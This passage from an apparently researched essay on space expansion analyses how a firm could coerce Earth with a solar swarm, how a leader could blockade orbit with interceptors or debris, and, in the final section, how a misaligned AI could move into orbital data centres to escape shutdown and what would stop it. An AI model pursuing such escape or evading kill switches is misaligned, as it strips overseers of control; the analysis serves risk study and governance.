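Some critics think a superior intelligence on Earth could beat a swarm, and Stone agrees. He says he would be frightened if he controlled a swarm run by human-level AI while someone on Earth had a superintelligence. But this objection holds only while the company lacks the better AI. If the company bought, copied or stole equally good software, it could run vastly more of it than anyone on Earth.

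### Energy and goods for sale

The company could also beam energy to Earth and threaten to cut it off. How much it could sell depends on heat, because nearly all the energy people use ends up warming their surroundings. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a simple formula for the warming:

Δ*T* = *T*₀ × [(1 + 4*Q* / (*S*(1 − *A*)))^(1/4) − 1].

*T*₀ is Earth's average temperature, about 288 K. *S* is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre, and *A* is the share that Earth reflects, about 0.3. *Q* is the added heat per square metre, averaged over Earth's surface. Multiplying *Q* by Earth's surface area, 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, gives the total power the company could deliver.

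| Power added to Earth | Multiple of human energy use in 2025 | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 × 10¹⁴ watts | 9 | 0.1°C |
| 1.7 × 10¹⁵ watts | 90 | 1°C |
| 5.1 × 10¹⁵ watts | 270 | 3°C |
| 1.0 × 10¹⁶ watts | 550 | 6°C |

Detailed climate models give similar or slightly higher figures. *Estimating global warming from anthropogenic heat emissions* (Steiglechner, Martin and Feulner, 2019) finds that ten times today's waste heat would add 0.1–0.2°C. The warming in the last row of the table is already dangerous, since Balbi and Lingam cite modelling in which rapid warming of about 6°C is enough to make biodiversity collapse worldwide.

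The company could therefore sell roughly 90 times present human energy use before warming the planet by one degree, or a little more if its beams replaced fuels that already release heat. These sales would use only about one part in 230 million of the output of a swarm 0.1% complete. The energy would also have to be spread out. If the company sent all of it to the mainland United States, the country would receive nearly as much heat per square metre from the beams as Earth's surface and air absorb from the Sun on average. UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux* reports that waste heat over western Europe already averaged 0.68 watts per square metre in 2005, 24 times the global average.

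Customers could also generate their own solar power on Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a small part of Earth's surface could supply a hundredfold increase in energy, which is close to the amount the company could beam down for one degree of warming. Solar panels floating on dark water would add very little heat, because the water would have absorbed most of that light anyway. A country that built its own panels could refuse the company's terms. Threatening to cut off power would work best against countries that had let their own power stations close.

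The company could use more of its energy to supply Earth by exporting goods made in space. A kilogram arriving from deep space hits the atmosphere at 11 kilometres a second or more and releases at least 60 megajoules as it slows. That is slightly more than the electricity needed to smelt a kilogram of aluminium, so importing aluminium from space would heat Earth about as much as making it here. Chips and other complex products take far more energy per kilogram to make, so they would be better exports, though customers could still refuse to buy them.

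### Force and sunlight

At its height, the East India Company, a trading company, had an army twice the size of Britain's, according to *Asteroid Mining and Avoiding the Repetition of History*. A company with a swarm could also build weapons. For example, it could use mirrors 100 metres across to focus a laser on a circle of Earth less than four kilometres wide, from as far away as the Sun. With a terawatt of power, about a twentieth of what humanity uses, the beam would be about a hundred times as bright as sunlight.

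Cities and launch sites don't move, so the eight-minute delay wouldn't protect them. Clouds and haze might, at least for a while. Governments could retaliate against the company's staff, owners and property on Earth, so the company's threat would be most credible if its leaders had moved beyond the governments' reach, or if it were run by an AI that didn't care about those people or that property.

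Blocking some of Earth's sunlight would take relatively little material. A shade about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, in the direction of the Sun, can stay between the two with small corrections. To block 10% of Earth's sunlight from there, it would need an area of about 15 million square kilometres, slightly less than Russia's. At one kilogram per square metre, it would weigh 15 billion tonnes, about 0.2% of the mass of the asteroid Eros.

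The formula for waste heat also works for lost sunlight. If a shade blocks a share *f*, the temperature changes by

*T*₀ × [(1 − *f*)^(1/4) − 1].

Blocking 1% of Earth's sunlight would cool the planet by about 0.7°C. Blocking 10% would cool it by 7.5°C, more than the temperature difference between today and the last ice age by most estimates. The actual cooling would probably be greater, because spreading ice would reflect more sunlight.

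Shading the Earth would be a poor way to coerce a particular country. The shade would darken the whole planet, including the company's customers and its home country, and the oceans would take years to cool fully. The shade would also be a huge target in a known place, much closer to Earth than the rest of the swarm. Only an owner who no longer needed anyone on Earth could make the threat convincingly.

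A swarm could harm Earth without anyone intending it to. If evenly spread collectors inside Earth's orbit caught 5% of the Sun's light, Earth would lose about 5% of its daylight, although some of the energy would reach it as infrared from the warm collectors. Collectors outside Earth's orbit would send heat back towards Earth. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports that a complete outer swarm would warm Earth by 140°C.

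As a compromise, *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) proposes a partial swarm at about twice Earth's distance from the Sun. It would generate 4% of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3°C. But it would use 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, roughly 65 times the mass of the asteroid belt, so a company that mined only asteroids would need much thinner cells.

People on Earth would therefore have good reason to demand limits once a swarm captured a few per cent of the Sun's output, but by then it might be too late to enforce them. A swarm that doubled every eight months would grow from 0.1% to 4% in about three and a half years.

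### Rivals on Earth

Some critics of Stone's scenario think he concentrates on the wrong growth curve. If a company has machines that can multiply on asteroids, other people probably have machines that can multiply on Earth, where conditions are easier, and would start using them at once.

Stone replies that a weaker competitor could still overtake the leader by going into space while others concentrated on Earth. It might already own mines and factories in space, or be willing to spend far more than its rivals thought sensible. Those rivals might be too busy competing for survival on Earth to spare the money. The weaker competitor might also build up slowly and secretly until it had enough equipment to grow fast.

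An economy that at first stayed on Earth could catch up with the company despite a surprisingly late start in space. Suppose the rest of the world ignored space while its $400 trillion of productive capital grew a hundredfold, then sent 1% of it into space. That investment would be worth $400 trillion, or 800,000 times the company's original $500 million. Doubling every eight months, the company would take about 13 years to grow that much. An economy on Earth that doubled every two years would grow a hundredfold in the same 13 years, so its investment would match the company's capital.

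This comparison assumes that the world could launch that much equipment and that the company wouldn't stop it from doing so. If the world waited much longer, heat would slow its growth on Earth while the company kept doubling. A company with a small seed therefore has to keep its lead for well over a decade, during which any large country could overtake it by spending heavily on space.

### The company's own government

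The company's home government could tax it, break it up or take it over, but might not want to. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), summarising Marcuzzi and Terzi's work, says that no American administration has a strong incentive to curb SpaceX, because doing so would slow the country in its race with China. Terzi warns that "Governments depend on companies they cannot command". He and Marcuzzi suggest that the United States use its space contracts to impose conditions on competition and access to data.

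Britain eventually took control of the East India Company. Parliament began to regulate it more closely in 1773 and took over its rule of India in 1858, almost a century after the company gained the right to tax Bengal. If a mining company's collectors doubled in number every eight months, a government that took a tenth as long to act, a little over nine years, would face a swarm about 16,000 times larger than at the start.

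The government would have the most influence early on, while the company still needed chips, rockets and engineers from Earth. After that, much would depend on whom the company's AI obeyed. If it obeyed the company's lawful directors, the government could replace them and gain control of the swarm, leaving one country with most of the Sun's usable energy. If the AI obeyed the founders personally, a court order would not affect control of the swarm, and the government would have to find the founders and force them to instruct the AI.

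## The leader in launch closes the way to orbit

An early leader in space might hold off richer rivals by launch denial, preventing others from reaching or passing through Earth orbit. The leader could put weapons in orbit that destroy rockets as they climb, or leave so much debris in low orbits that few rockets get through.

### Who can reach orbit

SpaceX rockets carry most of the mass that reaches orbit. Marcuzzi and Terzi calculate that the company's share of the world total rose from under 10% in 2014 to nearly 80% in 2025, although a summary by the Bennett School of Public Policy, where Terzi works, gives about 75%. SpaceX launched 94% of the American total, so the United States must have launched 80–85% of the world total. In China, the state-owned company CASC had 93% of the market.

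The ability to reach orbit at all is less concentrated. The investment firm a16z counts 14 organisations that successfully launched more than one orbital rocket in 2025, six of them Chinese and four American. America's rivals can reach orbit, but not yet as cheaply or as often.

Reusable rockets explain much of that gap. Recovering a rocket pays only if it flies often, and for decades there were too few customers to justify the investment. SpaceX became its own customer by building Starlink, a network of internet satellites that accounted for 72% of its launches in 2025. Frequent flights cut its costs, which made more satellites affordable, and revenue from the satellites funded further development. Marcuzzi and Terzi expect this cycle to make it steadily harder for competitors to catch up. Two Chinese rockets designed for reuse, Zhuque-3 and Long March 12A, reached orbit on their first flights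 in December 2025, but both lost their boosters on the way down.

Starship could widen the gap much further. It first reached orbit in late September 2026, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Reaches Orbit, Deploys Next-Gen Starlinks* (2026). TechSpot's *SpaceX's Starship finally reaches orbit and puts 26 Starlink satellites into space* (2026) reports that it released 26 satellites. On the next flight, a 22-hour test in November, SpaceX called off its attempt to catch the returning booster, as *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test* reports. The Aerospace Corporation (2026) describes one other commercial effort to build such a large rocket, Blue Origin's New Glenn, which is also American.

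Starship would have to fly far more often than it does now for the United States to reach the 99% share of launch capacity that Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, discussed on Forethought's podcast. Fin Moorhouse's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (Forethought, 2025) puts the payload that reached orbit in 2024 at about 2,000 tonnes. If other countries launch 15% of that, or 300 tonnes a year, the United States would need to launch about 30,000 tonnes a year to hold 99%. At 150 tonnes a flight, that is about 200 Starship flights a year. Starship has flown 15 times in total. If reusable rockets let the rest of the world launch five times as much as now, the United States would need about 1,000 flights a year.

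Even a 99% share of launches would not keep out a rival with its own rockets. A rival able to put 300 tonnes a year into low orbit could probably deliver the 7.7 tonnes of equipment that Metzger and colleagues would send to the Moon first. A dominant launch company can shut out customers who have no rockets by refusing to carry their payloads. The Next Web's *SpaceX is crowding rivals off the rockets they depend on* quotes company filings in which SpaceX says it "may prioritize our own launch payloads" over those of the government and outside customers. The leader would need force to stop a country that builds its own rockets.

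### Interceptors in orbit

The United States is already planning a weapon that might do this. In January 2025, President Trump ordered a missile defence system, now called Golden Dome, that would include large numbers of interceptors in orbit. Each would be a satellite that rams a missile while the missile's engines are still burning. An early-warning satellite would spot the hot exhaust, computers would work out where the missile was heading, and a nearby interceptor would fire its rocket and steer into the missile's path.

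The interceptor has to reach the missile before its engines stop, because the bright exhaust then disappears and the missile can release its warheads along with decoys. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) takes 4 kilometres a second as the most feasible interceptor speed and allows up to 45 seconds between the missile's launch and the interceptor's departure. An old Russian Topol missile burns for 186 seconds, so an interceptor that leaves after 45 seconds has 141 seconds to reach it and can travel about 560 kilometres in that time.

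At any moment, most interceptors are much further away than that. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes and can't wait above a missile base. If interceptors are spread evenly around the globe, the share within reach of one launch is roughly

[*v*(*t*₁ − *t*₂)]² / 4*R*²,

where *v* is the interceptor's speed, *t*₁ is how long the target burns, *t*₂ is the delay before the interceptor leaves, and *R* is Earth's radius. This simplifies the method that Stein and colleagues use, which also accounts for the latitudes the system has to cover and the size of the launch area. The table applies it to three missiles and to a rocket that takes a little over eight minutes to reach orbit.

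| Target | Burn time | Distance an interceptor can cover | Share of interceptors in reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical fast-burning missile | 100 seconds | 220 km | 1 in 3,400 |
| Topol | 186 seconds | 560 km | 1 in 510 |
| SS-18, a large Russian missile | about 255 seconds | 840 km | 1 in 230 |
| Rocket going to orbit | about 500 seconds | 1,820 km | 1 in 49 |

If Russia launched 100 Topols together from one area, the United States would need about 51,000 interceptors in orbit to have one for each missile, and twice as many to allow for one miss per missile.

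Stein and colleagues find that, depending on the threat, a useful system would need between several thousand and tens of thousands of interceptors and would cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars to set up. About a fifth of the satellites would fall out of orbit or fail every year, so the owner would have to keep replacing them. Russia and China could also defeat the system fairly easily, for example by building missiles that burn for less time. The physicists Lamb and Grego (2026) are even more critical in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*.

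Better technology would help only up to a point. A faster interceptor needs much more fuel, and Stein and colleagues cite an estimate that a 9.9-kilometre-a-second interceptor would weigh nearly 20 tonnes. Cutting the delay from 45 seconds to 15 would leave people almost no time to decide whether to fire. Stein and colleagues warn that such a system might destroy peaceful space launches by mistake.

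### Rockets are easier targets than missiles

A leader who wanted to close the way to orbit would destroy rivals' launches. The same hardware could both reach orbit and attack those launches, since missiles and space rockets are closely related. Russia's Dnepr space rocket, for example, uses the first two stages of the SS-18 missile and flies from the same silos.

The long climb to orbit makes a space rocket much easier to hit. By the simplified formula, about 4,900 interceptors would be enough to put one within reach of each of 100 rockets launched together from one area. That is less than a tenth of the number needed against 100 Topols and about half the number of satellites in Starlink. If the rival could launch only ten rockets at once, the leader would need about 490 interceptors.

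A missile's warheads reach their targets in about half an hour, but a payload bound for the Moon might spend days in orbit first, giving the leader a second chance to attack it. The United States may already have weapons that could do this. *The myth of the space Pearl Harbor* (Gilbert, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Air Force Secretary announced that America had "on-orbit space control weapons", but declined to say what kind or how many.

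The political scientist Everett Dolman argued in 2002 that control of Earth orbit would bring dominance on the ground, but Stone and colleagues believe they are the first to estimate the cost of keeping rivals out of orbit. They calculate that interceptors able to cover today's launch sites would cost $150–390 billion to set up and $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years, about four times as much, as you would expect if the satellites last five years. By comparison, they cite an estimate of about $1.2 trillion over 20 years for Golden Dome, so the United States could afford either.

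The leader in launch would also pay less than anyone else to launch interceptors. Stein and colleagues use the $74 million SpaceX charges customers for a Falcon 9 launch, but cite a report that a launch costs the company as little as $15 million. The lower launch cost is useful mainly for replacing satellites, because the interceptors themselves would still be expensive.

### How a rival could break the blockade

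A rival could launch more rockets at once than the interceptors nearby could handle. Each extra rocket in the salvo would force the leader to add about 49 interceptors, because only one of them would be in position to intercept it. The estimates from Stein and colleagues imply that an interceptor costs very roughly $10 million including launch, so each extra rocket would cost the leader nearly $500 million. A rocket like Falcon 9 costs far less than that, and some rockets in the salvo could be empty.

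Today's launch sites have too few pads for such a salvo. Stone and colleagues priced the blockade for those sites, so a rival that built dozens of new pads close together would make it more expensive. The leader would see the construction from orbit and have time to respond, but the rival could keep adding pads.

A rival could also attack the interceptors, whose orbits are predictable. In the simplified model, only about 2% of them could reach any given launch, so destroying those would open a gap. The gap would soon move away, so the rival would need to open another for each group of launches. Parrack's podcast episode also covers jamming, hacking and ground-based lasers, which might disable interceptors without a missile for each one.

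The leader could replace its losses faster than anyone else, as long as it could still launch. Gilbert and colleagues argue that American strategy should focus on staying power in a long war rather than a surprise first strike, and that future advantage depends on an industry that can keep launching during the fighting. With 99% of launch capacity, the leader would be well placed for a war of attrition. But its launch sites are large, fixed and few, and a rival with nothing left to lose in space might attack them.

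Even a partly effective blockade could do a lot of damage. If interceptors stopped 90% of rockets, a rival would have to launch ten, on average, for each one that got through. Ten attempts would give it a 65% chance of getting at least one past the interceptors (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But one shipment might not be enough, because a young lunar industry still imports its chips and other parts that are hard to make. The rival would have to get supplies through repeatedly. Once it had machines that could make everything they needed, one successful launch would be enough for its lunar industry to start growing.

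The leader would also have trouble telling dangerous launches from harmless ones. A seed for a lunar factory looks much like any other large payload from the outside, so the leader would have to stop every big rocket or insist on inspecting its cargo. Stopping them all would keep the rival from launching weather, communications and military satellites, giving it an immediate reason to fight.

### Nuclear weapons

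A blockade would also affect nuclear deterrence. If a leader could stop all its rivals' missiles, it would hardly need to keep those rivals out of space, because they could no longer retaliate against anything it did on Earth. But a system built to stop space rockets would stop far fewer missiles than that. Of the 4,900 interceptors that could cover 100 rockets launched together, only about ten would be in reach of a salvo of Russian Topol missiles. Russia has hundreds of long-range missiles on land, and more on submarines.

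The leader would probably be able to shoot down its rivals' space rockets before it could stop their missiles, so a rival could still threaten nuclear war if its rockets were attacked. The threat would be hard to believe over one lost satellite, since carrying it out could destroy the rival itself. It would be easier to believe if losing access to space meant permanently losing the country's independence, though the rival's leaders might struggle to tell when they had reached that point.

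Even a weak missile defence could make nuclear war more likely. If the leader destroyed most of a rival's missiles in a surprise attack, a few interceptors might be enough to stop the rest. A rival that feared this might build more missiles, prepare to launch them faster, or attack the interceptors before the system was complete. Stein and colleagues expect interceptors in orbit to encourage destabilising responses of this sort. (A rival might also attack the leader's launch sites before its space industry could break out.)

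Parrack expects the United States to build the ability to lock rivals out of orbit but not use it. He is probably right if the American government behaves much like recent ones. Under the Outer Space Treaty, all countries are free to explore and use space. To enforce a blockade, the United States would have to destroy the peaceful rockets of a nuclear-armed country, perhaps for years, for a benefit that might be decades away. It could get some of that benefit by keeping the interceptors as a threat and negotiating. But restraint would be less likely if a small group took power and expected to keep it.

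### How much debris a rocket meets

Debris could block a route to orbit without anyone firing at a rocket, and it might build up by accident. Nearly 15,000 tonnes of human-made objects are in orbit. When two of them collide, the fragments can hit other satellites and create more fragments. If collisions create debris faster than it falls back to Earth or is removed, the result is a runaway process called Kessler syndrome.

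Moorhouse sets out a simple model of the danger to a rocket passing through. The expected number of lethal hits is

E[*C*] = *nσvT*,

where *n* is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, *σ* is the rocket's frontal area, *v* is its speed relative to the fragments, and *T* is the time it spends among them. Multiplying the area, speed and time gives the volume of space that the rocket sweeps through, and multiplying by *n* gives the number of fragments in that volume. The chance of getting through without a lethal hit is e^(−E[*C*]).

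The hardest number to measure is *n*, so he works backwards from satellites. He estimates that a satellite with a frontal area of one square metre that couldn't steer out of the way would last between 1,000 and 10,000 years before a fragment destroyed it. That implies about 10⁻¹¹ lethal hits per square metre per second. A rocket with a frontal area of 100 square metres takes about 500 seconds to climb through the main debris zone, so

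E[*C*] ≈ 10⁻¹¹ × 100 × 500 = 5 × 10⁻⁷,

or one lethal hit per two million launches. Direct estimates of how many fragments there are run from 10 to 10,000 times higher than his value of *n*, presumably because many impacts do little harm. But even if the highest estimate were right and every impact were lethal, only about one launch in 200 would fail.

A rocket is relatively safe because it crosses the debris quickly. The rocket in this example is 100 times larger than the satellite, but in one climb it meets only as much debris as the satellite meets in 14 hours.

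### A runaway cascade

To see when collisions might run away, Moorhouse uses the equation

d*N*/d*t* = *L* − *λN* + *βN*²,

where *N* is the number of objects in low orbit, *L* is the number launched each year, *λ* is the share that comes down each year, and *β* sets the rate at which collisions create new ones. The last term contains *N*² because doubling the number of objects gives each one twice as many others to hit.

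Removing debris makes a large difference in this model. Moorhouse starts with 20,000 objects, adds 3,000 a year and sets *β* at 10⁻⁶. If 5% of objects come down each year, the total passes 200,000 within about 35 years and then grows faster. If 12% come down each year, the total settles at about 35,000. The equation exaggerates how bad a cascade would get because it treats every small fragment as if it were as large and destructive as a satellite.

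He thinks a cascade would be more likely than not within ten years of an industrial explosion if countries kept ignoring disposal rules and nobody improved cleanup or avoidance. His rough guess for the overall chance of one this century is 25%. To test the effect on launches, he makes pessimistic assumptions about how many fragments a cascade would produce, then multiplies the result by up to 50 to allow for much more mass in orbit.

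| | Danger compared with today | Lethal hits per satellite per year | Lethal hits per launch | Extra cost per successful launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | less than 0.001 | 0.0000005 | almost none |
| Severe cascade | 10,000 times | about 2 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| Severe cascade with 50 times the mass | 500,000 times | about 100 | 0.25 | 28% |

In the last row, a rocket has a 78% chance of getting through, so an operator would need to launch about 1.28 rockets for each success. That adds about 28% to launch costs, not counting lost payloads, but the expense is still small for a country that fears permanent domination. Satellites would be practically unusable, however, because an unprotected one would typically suffer a lethal hit within a few days.

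This reassuring result applies only to rockets that leave quickly. Starship's planned flights to the Moon need to refuel in low orbit, which could take days or weeks. In the worst case in the table, a spacecraft with a frontal area of 100 square metres would take about 43 lethal hits in a day. It could avoid this by heading straight for deep space with a much smaller payload, or by refuelling below the worst of the debris, where the thin upper atmosphere drags fragments down quickly. A cascade might add far more than 28% to the cost of sending heavy equipment to the Moon without closing the route.

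### Shields and deliberate blockades

The danger rises steeply as debris increases. At 10 expected hits per launch, an actor would need about 15,000 attempts to have an even chance of getting one rocket through. At 100 expected hits, no realistic number of unprotected rockets would be enough. Moorhouse worries more about someone deliberately creating these conditions than about an accidental cascade.

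He underestimates how hard this would be, because a conversion error makes his tonnages ten times too low. Reaching 100 expected hits would take about 580,000 tonnes by his formula, not 58,000. That is almost 300 times the payload launched in 2024, or about 4,000 full Starship flights. The formula also assumes that every hit destroys the rocket, and he thinks the true amount could be 10 to 1,000 times larger. Nobody could launch that much in secret, and other countries would have time to intervene. The leader would also have to keep replacing the debris as it fell back to Earth.

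Shielding also helps the rocket. If the shield stops a share *s* of the fragments that would otherwise be lethal, the expected number of lethal hits falls to (1 − *s*)E[*C*]. If 100 lethal hits are expected without a shield, one that stops 99% of them reduces the expected number to one, which gives the rocket a 37% chance of getting through. A shield that stops 99.9% raises the chance to 90%.

Spacecraft such as the International Space Station already use suitable shields, in which a thin outer sheet breaks up an incoming fragment and the pieces spread out before they hit a thicker wall behind. Moorhouse considers a two-gram fragment moving at 10 kilometres a second, which carries as much energy as 24 grams of TNT. He calculates that an aluminium wall 0.66 centimetres thick, placed 20 centimetres behind the outer sheet, would stop it. Rocket tanks already have walls about half a centimetre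 thick. Without the outer sheet, the wall would have to be 4.6 centimetres thick and would weigh about 75 tonnes on a rocket the size of Falcon 9, more than twice the rocket's weight without fuel.

Larger rockets can carry shields more easily because their volume grows faster than their surface. But the calculation leaves out windows, engines and the extra drag of a double wall, and nobody has flown a launch rocket with such shielding all over. Moorhouse also cites the space station's survival for more than two decades, which is weaker evidence than it seems. His figures would predict between 5 and 48 lethal hits in 24 years on the station's frontal area of about 2,000 square metres, but he guesses that debris is 10 to 100 times less dangerous at the station's altitude, which could bring the prediction well below one. Much of the station's area is also solar panel, which can take a small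 hole without failing.

A leader that used debris to close the route would also destroy its own satellites, including any interceptors, so it couldn't combine the two kinds of blockade for long. It would also put its own supply line at risk, which would be disastrous for a lunar industry that still needed chips from Earth. Only an actor whose machines could already make everything they needed could leave Earth first and then close the route with debris. Moorhouse also considers a blockade started from the Moon and finds it less practical than one from Earth.

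Even a failed attempt to block the route to orbit could be dangerous. Governments use satellites to detect missile launches and verify compliance with arms control agreements. If debris destroyed those satellites, a country might be more tempted to strike first, or might mistake some other event for an attack. Countries can reduce the risk by banning weapons tests that shatter satellites, tracking smaller fragments and paying for cleanup. Moorhouse thinks these measures are worthwhile whether or not anyone tries to block the route.

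### How long a blockade would have to last

Debris would make space more expensive to use but wouldn't keep a determined country out. Interceptors could keep it out, because they can destroy one country's rockets while letting another's through. The blockade would matter only if it lasted until the leader's industry was too far ahead to catch.

To reach a 99% share against a rival with the same seed and doubling time, the leader needs a head start of about 6.6 doublings. At two years per doubling, it would have to keep the rival out of orbit for about 13 years. At the average yearly rate implied by Stone and colleagues' estimates, the interceptors would cost roughly $400 billion to $1 trillion over that period. The rival could use that time to build launch pads and anti-satellite weapons, and to decide whether to risk a war. It could also keep growing on Earth and prepare a much larger seed.

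At one month per doubling, the same lead takes about seven months to build. A government could plausibly spend that long deciding whether a few lost rockets justified a nuclear threat, and it could hardly build dozens of launch pads in that time. If it then got a seed through, it would need to send about 100 times as much equipment as the leader had started with to catch up.

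## A misaligned AI moves its operations into space

A country or company that dominated space would still be run by people who live on Earth. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might also try to dominate space. Nobody could walk into its data centre there and turn it off. It would have far more sunlight than on Earth and could expand without competing with people for land.

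An AI that moved to space would leave behind the industry that keeps it running, including every factory that makes advanced chips. The closest thing to an AI in space today is the orbital data centre, a group of satellites that carry AI chips and run them on solar power. If a misaligned AI ever ran in orbit, its developers would most likely have put it there to save money.

### From test satellites to a million

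So far companies have run only small tests in orbit. The start-up Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite carrying a single Nvidia H100 chip in 2025, according to Forethought. The Space Review credits Starcloud with training the first AI model in space that December. A Chinese group has 12 satellites in orbit and has run one of Alibaba's models on them.

Google launched the first satellite of its Project Suncatcher on 1 October 2026. It is the size of a refrigerator and carries four of Google's AI chips, according to NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026). The chips can run for only 15 minutes at a time because of the heat. The project's leader, Travis Beals, called it "a very minimal test" (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 and test the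 connection between them.

On 25 November 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, approved SpaceX's application to launch a million orbital data centres. *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) reports that SpaceX must launch the first by November 2033, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. The satellites would measure 70–75 metres and orbit at 500 to 1,002 kilometres, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). SpaceX presented the system as a step towards a civilisation that can "harness the Sun's full power" (quoted in FCC, 2026).

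The orbital computing that companies now plan would be a very small step toward large-scale expansion into space. *Escape Velocity*, Leicht's essay on how orbital computing would change AI policy, reports that Starcloud hopes to run 20 gigawatts of computing on 88,000 satellites. At the same power per satellite, SpaceX's planned million satellites would use about 230 gigawatts, which is roughly 1% of human energy use and less than a quadrillionth of the Sun's output.

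Even that would take many rocket launches. Leicht estimates 250 per gigawatt, so a million satellites would need about 57,000 launches, or 4,000 a year until 2040. American regulators currently allow Starship 145 launches a year. Via Satellite (2026), citing Reuters, reports SpaceX has warned investors that its orbital computing plans are unproven and may never be commercially viable.

### What launches would have to cost

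Forethought estimates that building and running one gigawatt of computing for five years would require $25.6 billion of chips, whether on Earth or in space.

| | Total cost over five years |
|---|---|
| On Earth, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| On Earth, with its own solar and gas power | $36.8 billion |
| On Earth, with its own solar power and batteries | $42.5 billion |
| In orbit, at $250 per kilogram launched | $48.2 billion |
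| In orbit, at $100 per kilogram | $35.0 billion |
| In orbit, at $50 per kilogram | $30.3 billion |

Orbit becomes competitive at a launch price of about $100 per kilogram, down from roughly $1,500 today. If a gigawatt takes 250 launches of 150 tonnes each, launching it costs about $56 billion now and would cost less than $4 billion at the lower price. The two cheaper orbital estimates also assume lighter equipment, so cheap rockets alone would not be enough.

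SpaceX would have to fly each Starship booster and upper stage about ten times to cut launch costs to $100 per kilogram. When Forethought published its estimates in May 2026, SpaceX had reused a booster but never an upper stage. Forethought thinks orbital data centres could compete within three to five years if Starship's development stays on track, but doubts they will provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030. A reader of Forethought's newsletter puts the chance of launches costing $100 per kilogram by 2032 below 5%.

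Cooling is another source of disagreement. Forethought calculates that light carbon-fibre radiators would make up only 2–5% of the total cost and, at 40°C, would need just over a square kilometre per gigawatt. Nobody has flown such radiators at that scale, and Tokos (2026), in *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk*, warns against basing policy on untested solutions. Google's 15-minute limit shows that the hardware still needs much development, although a first prototype is weak evidence of what a mature design could do.

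A successful orbital data centre could easily divide the work of answering questions among its satellites. Training a leading model is harder because it requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, and today's laser links between satellites carry far too little data for that. An AI confined to orbit could therefore run many copies of itself but would struggle to train a more capable successor.

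### Who could switch it off

Operators control satellites by sending commands from the ground. SpaceX (2026) told the FCC that its orbital data centres would communicate almost entirely by laser, with a radio backup for commands. Forethought considers the ground stations the weakest point in the system's security. It concludes that data centres in orbit would be easier to destroy than those on Earth but harder to steal from, because nobody could get inside.

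Leicht points out that satellites launched from the United States, and the companies that run them, remain under American law. If a company refused to shut down its satellites, the government could still arrest its managers or take over its control rooms. JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that companies are creating a digital territory beyond the reach of governments' kill switches.

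The law is much less useful if the AI no longer obeys the company. On Earth, soldiers could enter the building or an electricity supplier could cut the power. Leicht thinks that if the AI were in orbit, a government might have to choose between shooting down its own country's satellites and doing nothing. He wants every orbital data centre to have a remote shutdown system before launch, perhaps one that stops the chips automatically if contact with Earth is lost. He also warns that whoever controlled such a system would have great power.

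Shooting down the AI's satellites would work only while there were few of them. Forethought estimates that an anti-satellite weapon costs tens of millions of dollars, while a satellite costs a few million. Even at $10 million per weapon, destroying a million satellites one at a time would cost $10 trillion. Deliberately creating debris to destroy them would be cheaper. In the severe cascade that Moorhouse modelled, a satellite with a frontal area of one square metre suffers about two lethal hits a year, and SpaceX's data centres would be far larger targets. But the debris would also destroy everyone else's satellites, so governments might hesitate to create it until the AI had done serious damage.

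### Cut off from Earth

A government could also stop sending replacements. Forethought assumes that 9% of an orbital data centre's computing power fails each year, because nobody can repair it. After *t* years without deliveries, the share still working is

0.91^*t*,

so half is gone in a little over seven years. This may be optimistic. Forethought bases the rate on a cluster of 16,384 chips that Meta ran on Earth, which had 419 failures in 54 days. That works out at 17% a year if each failure disabled one chip. Technicians on Earth can fix many of those failures, but some of them would be permanent in orbit.

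An industry that made all its own parts, including chips, would not depend on deliveries. The table compares this independent industry with one that needs deliveries, assuming that the independent one doubles every two years.

| Years without deliveries | Data centre losing 9% a year | Data centre losing 17% a year | Independent industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% of original size | 83% | 1.4 times original size |
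| 5 | 62% | 39% | 5.7 times |
| 10 | 39% | 15% | 32 times |
| 20 | 15% | 2% | about 1,000 times |

The data centres would probably decline faster than this, because Starlink's thrusters are designed to last only five years. Keeping a million data centres running would take more than 11,000 launches a year. Leicht expects launch sites to become governments' main way to control AI if computing moves to orbit. A commenter on Forethought's report similarly argues that companies can choose among many places to build on Earth but have very little choice about who licenses their launches and radio frequencies.

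An AI that depended on orbital data centres would have a strong reason not to break with people on Earth. If it did, it would be safer from a sudden shutdown but would slowly lose its computing power. Breaking away would make sense only if it could count on someone to keep supplying it, or if it had machines in space that could make everything they needed, which nobody has built.

In 2026, Stone reached a similar conclusion about a superintelligent AI that controlled hundreds or thousands of commercial satellites but had no robots, factories or human helpers on the ground. He found that it could cause widespread disruption and coerce people to some extent, but could control only limited areas temporarily. People could switch to backup systems and repair the damage, while the AI could not replace its satellites. Stone estimates that losing GPS completely would cost the United States about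 $1 billion a day, roughly a tenth of the daily cost of COVID-19.

Stone's conclusion doesn't extend to an AI with self-replicating industry, because that AI could replace what people destroyed. It also has little bearing on an AI that used satellites alongside other kinds of power on Earth, a combination he thinks would make the satellites more dangerous.

### Whether it would spare Earth

Some people find the idea of an AI in space reassuring because they think the solar system is so large that a superintelligent AI wouldn't need Earth and would leave it alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn that AI could wipe out humanity, argued against this view in 2024.

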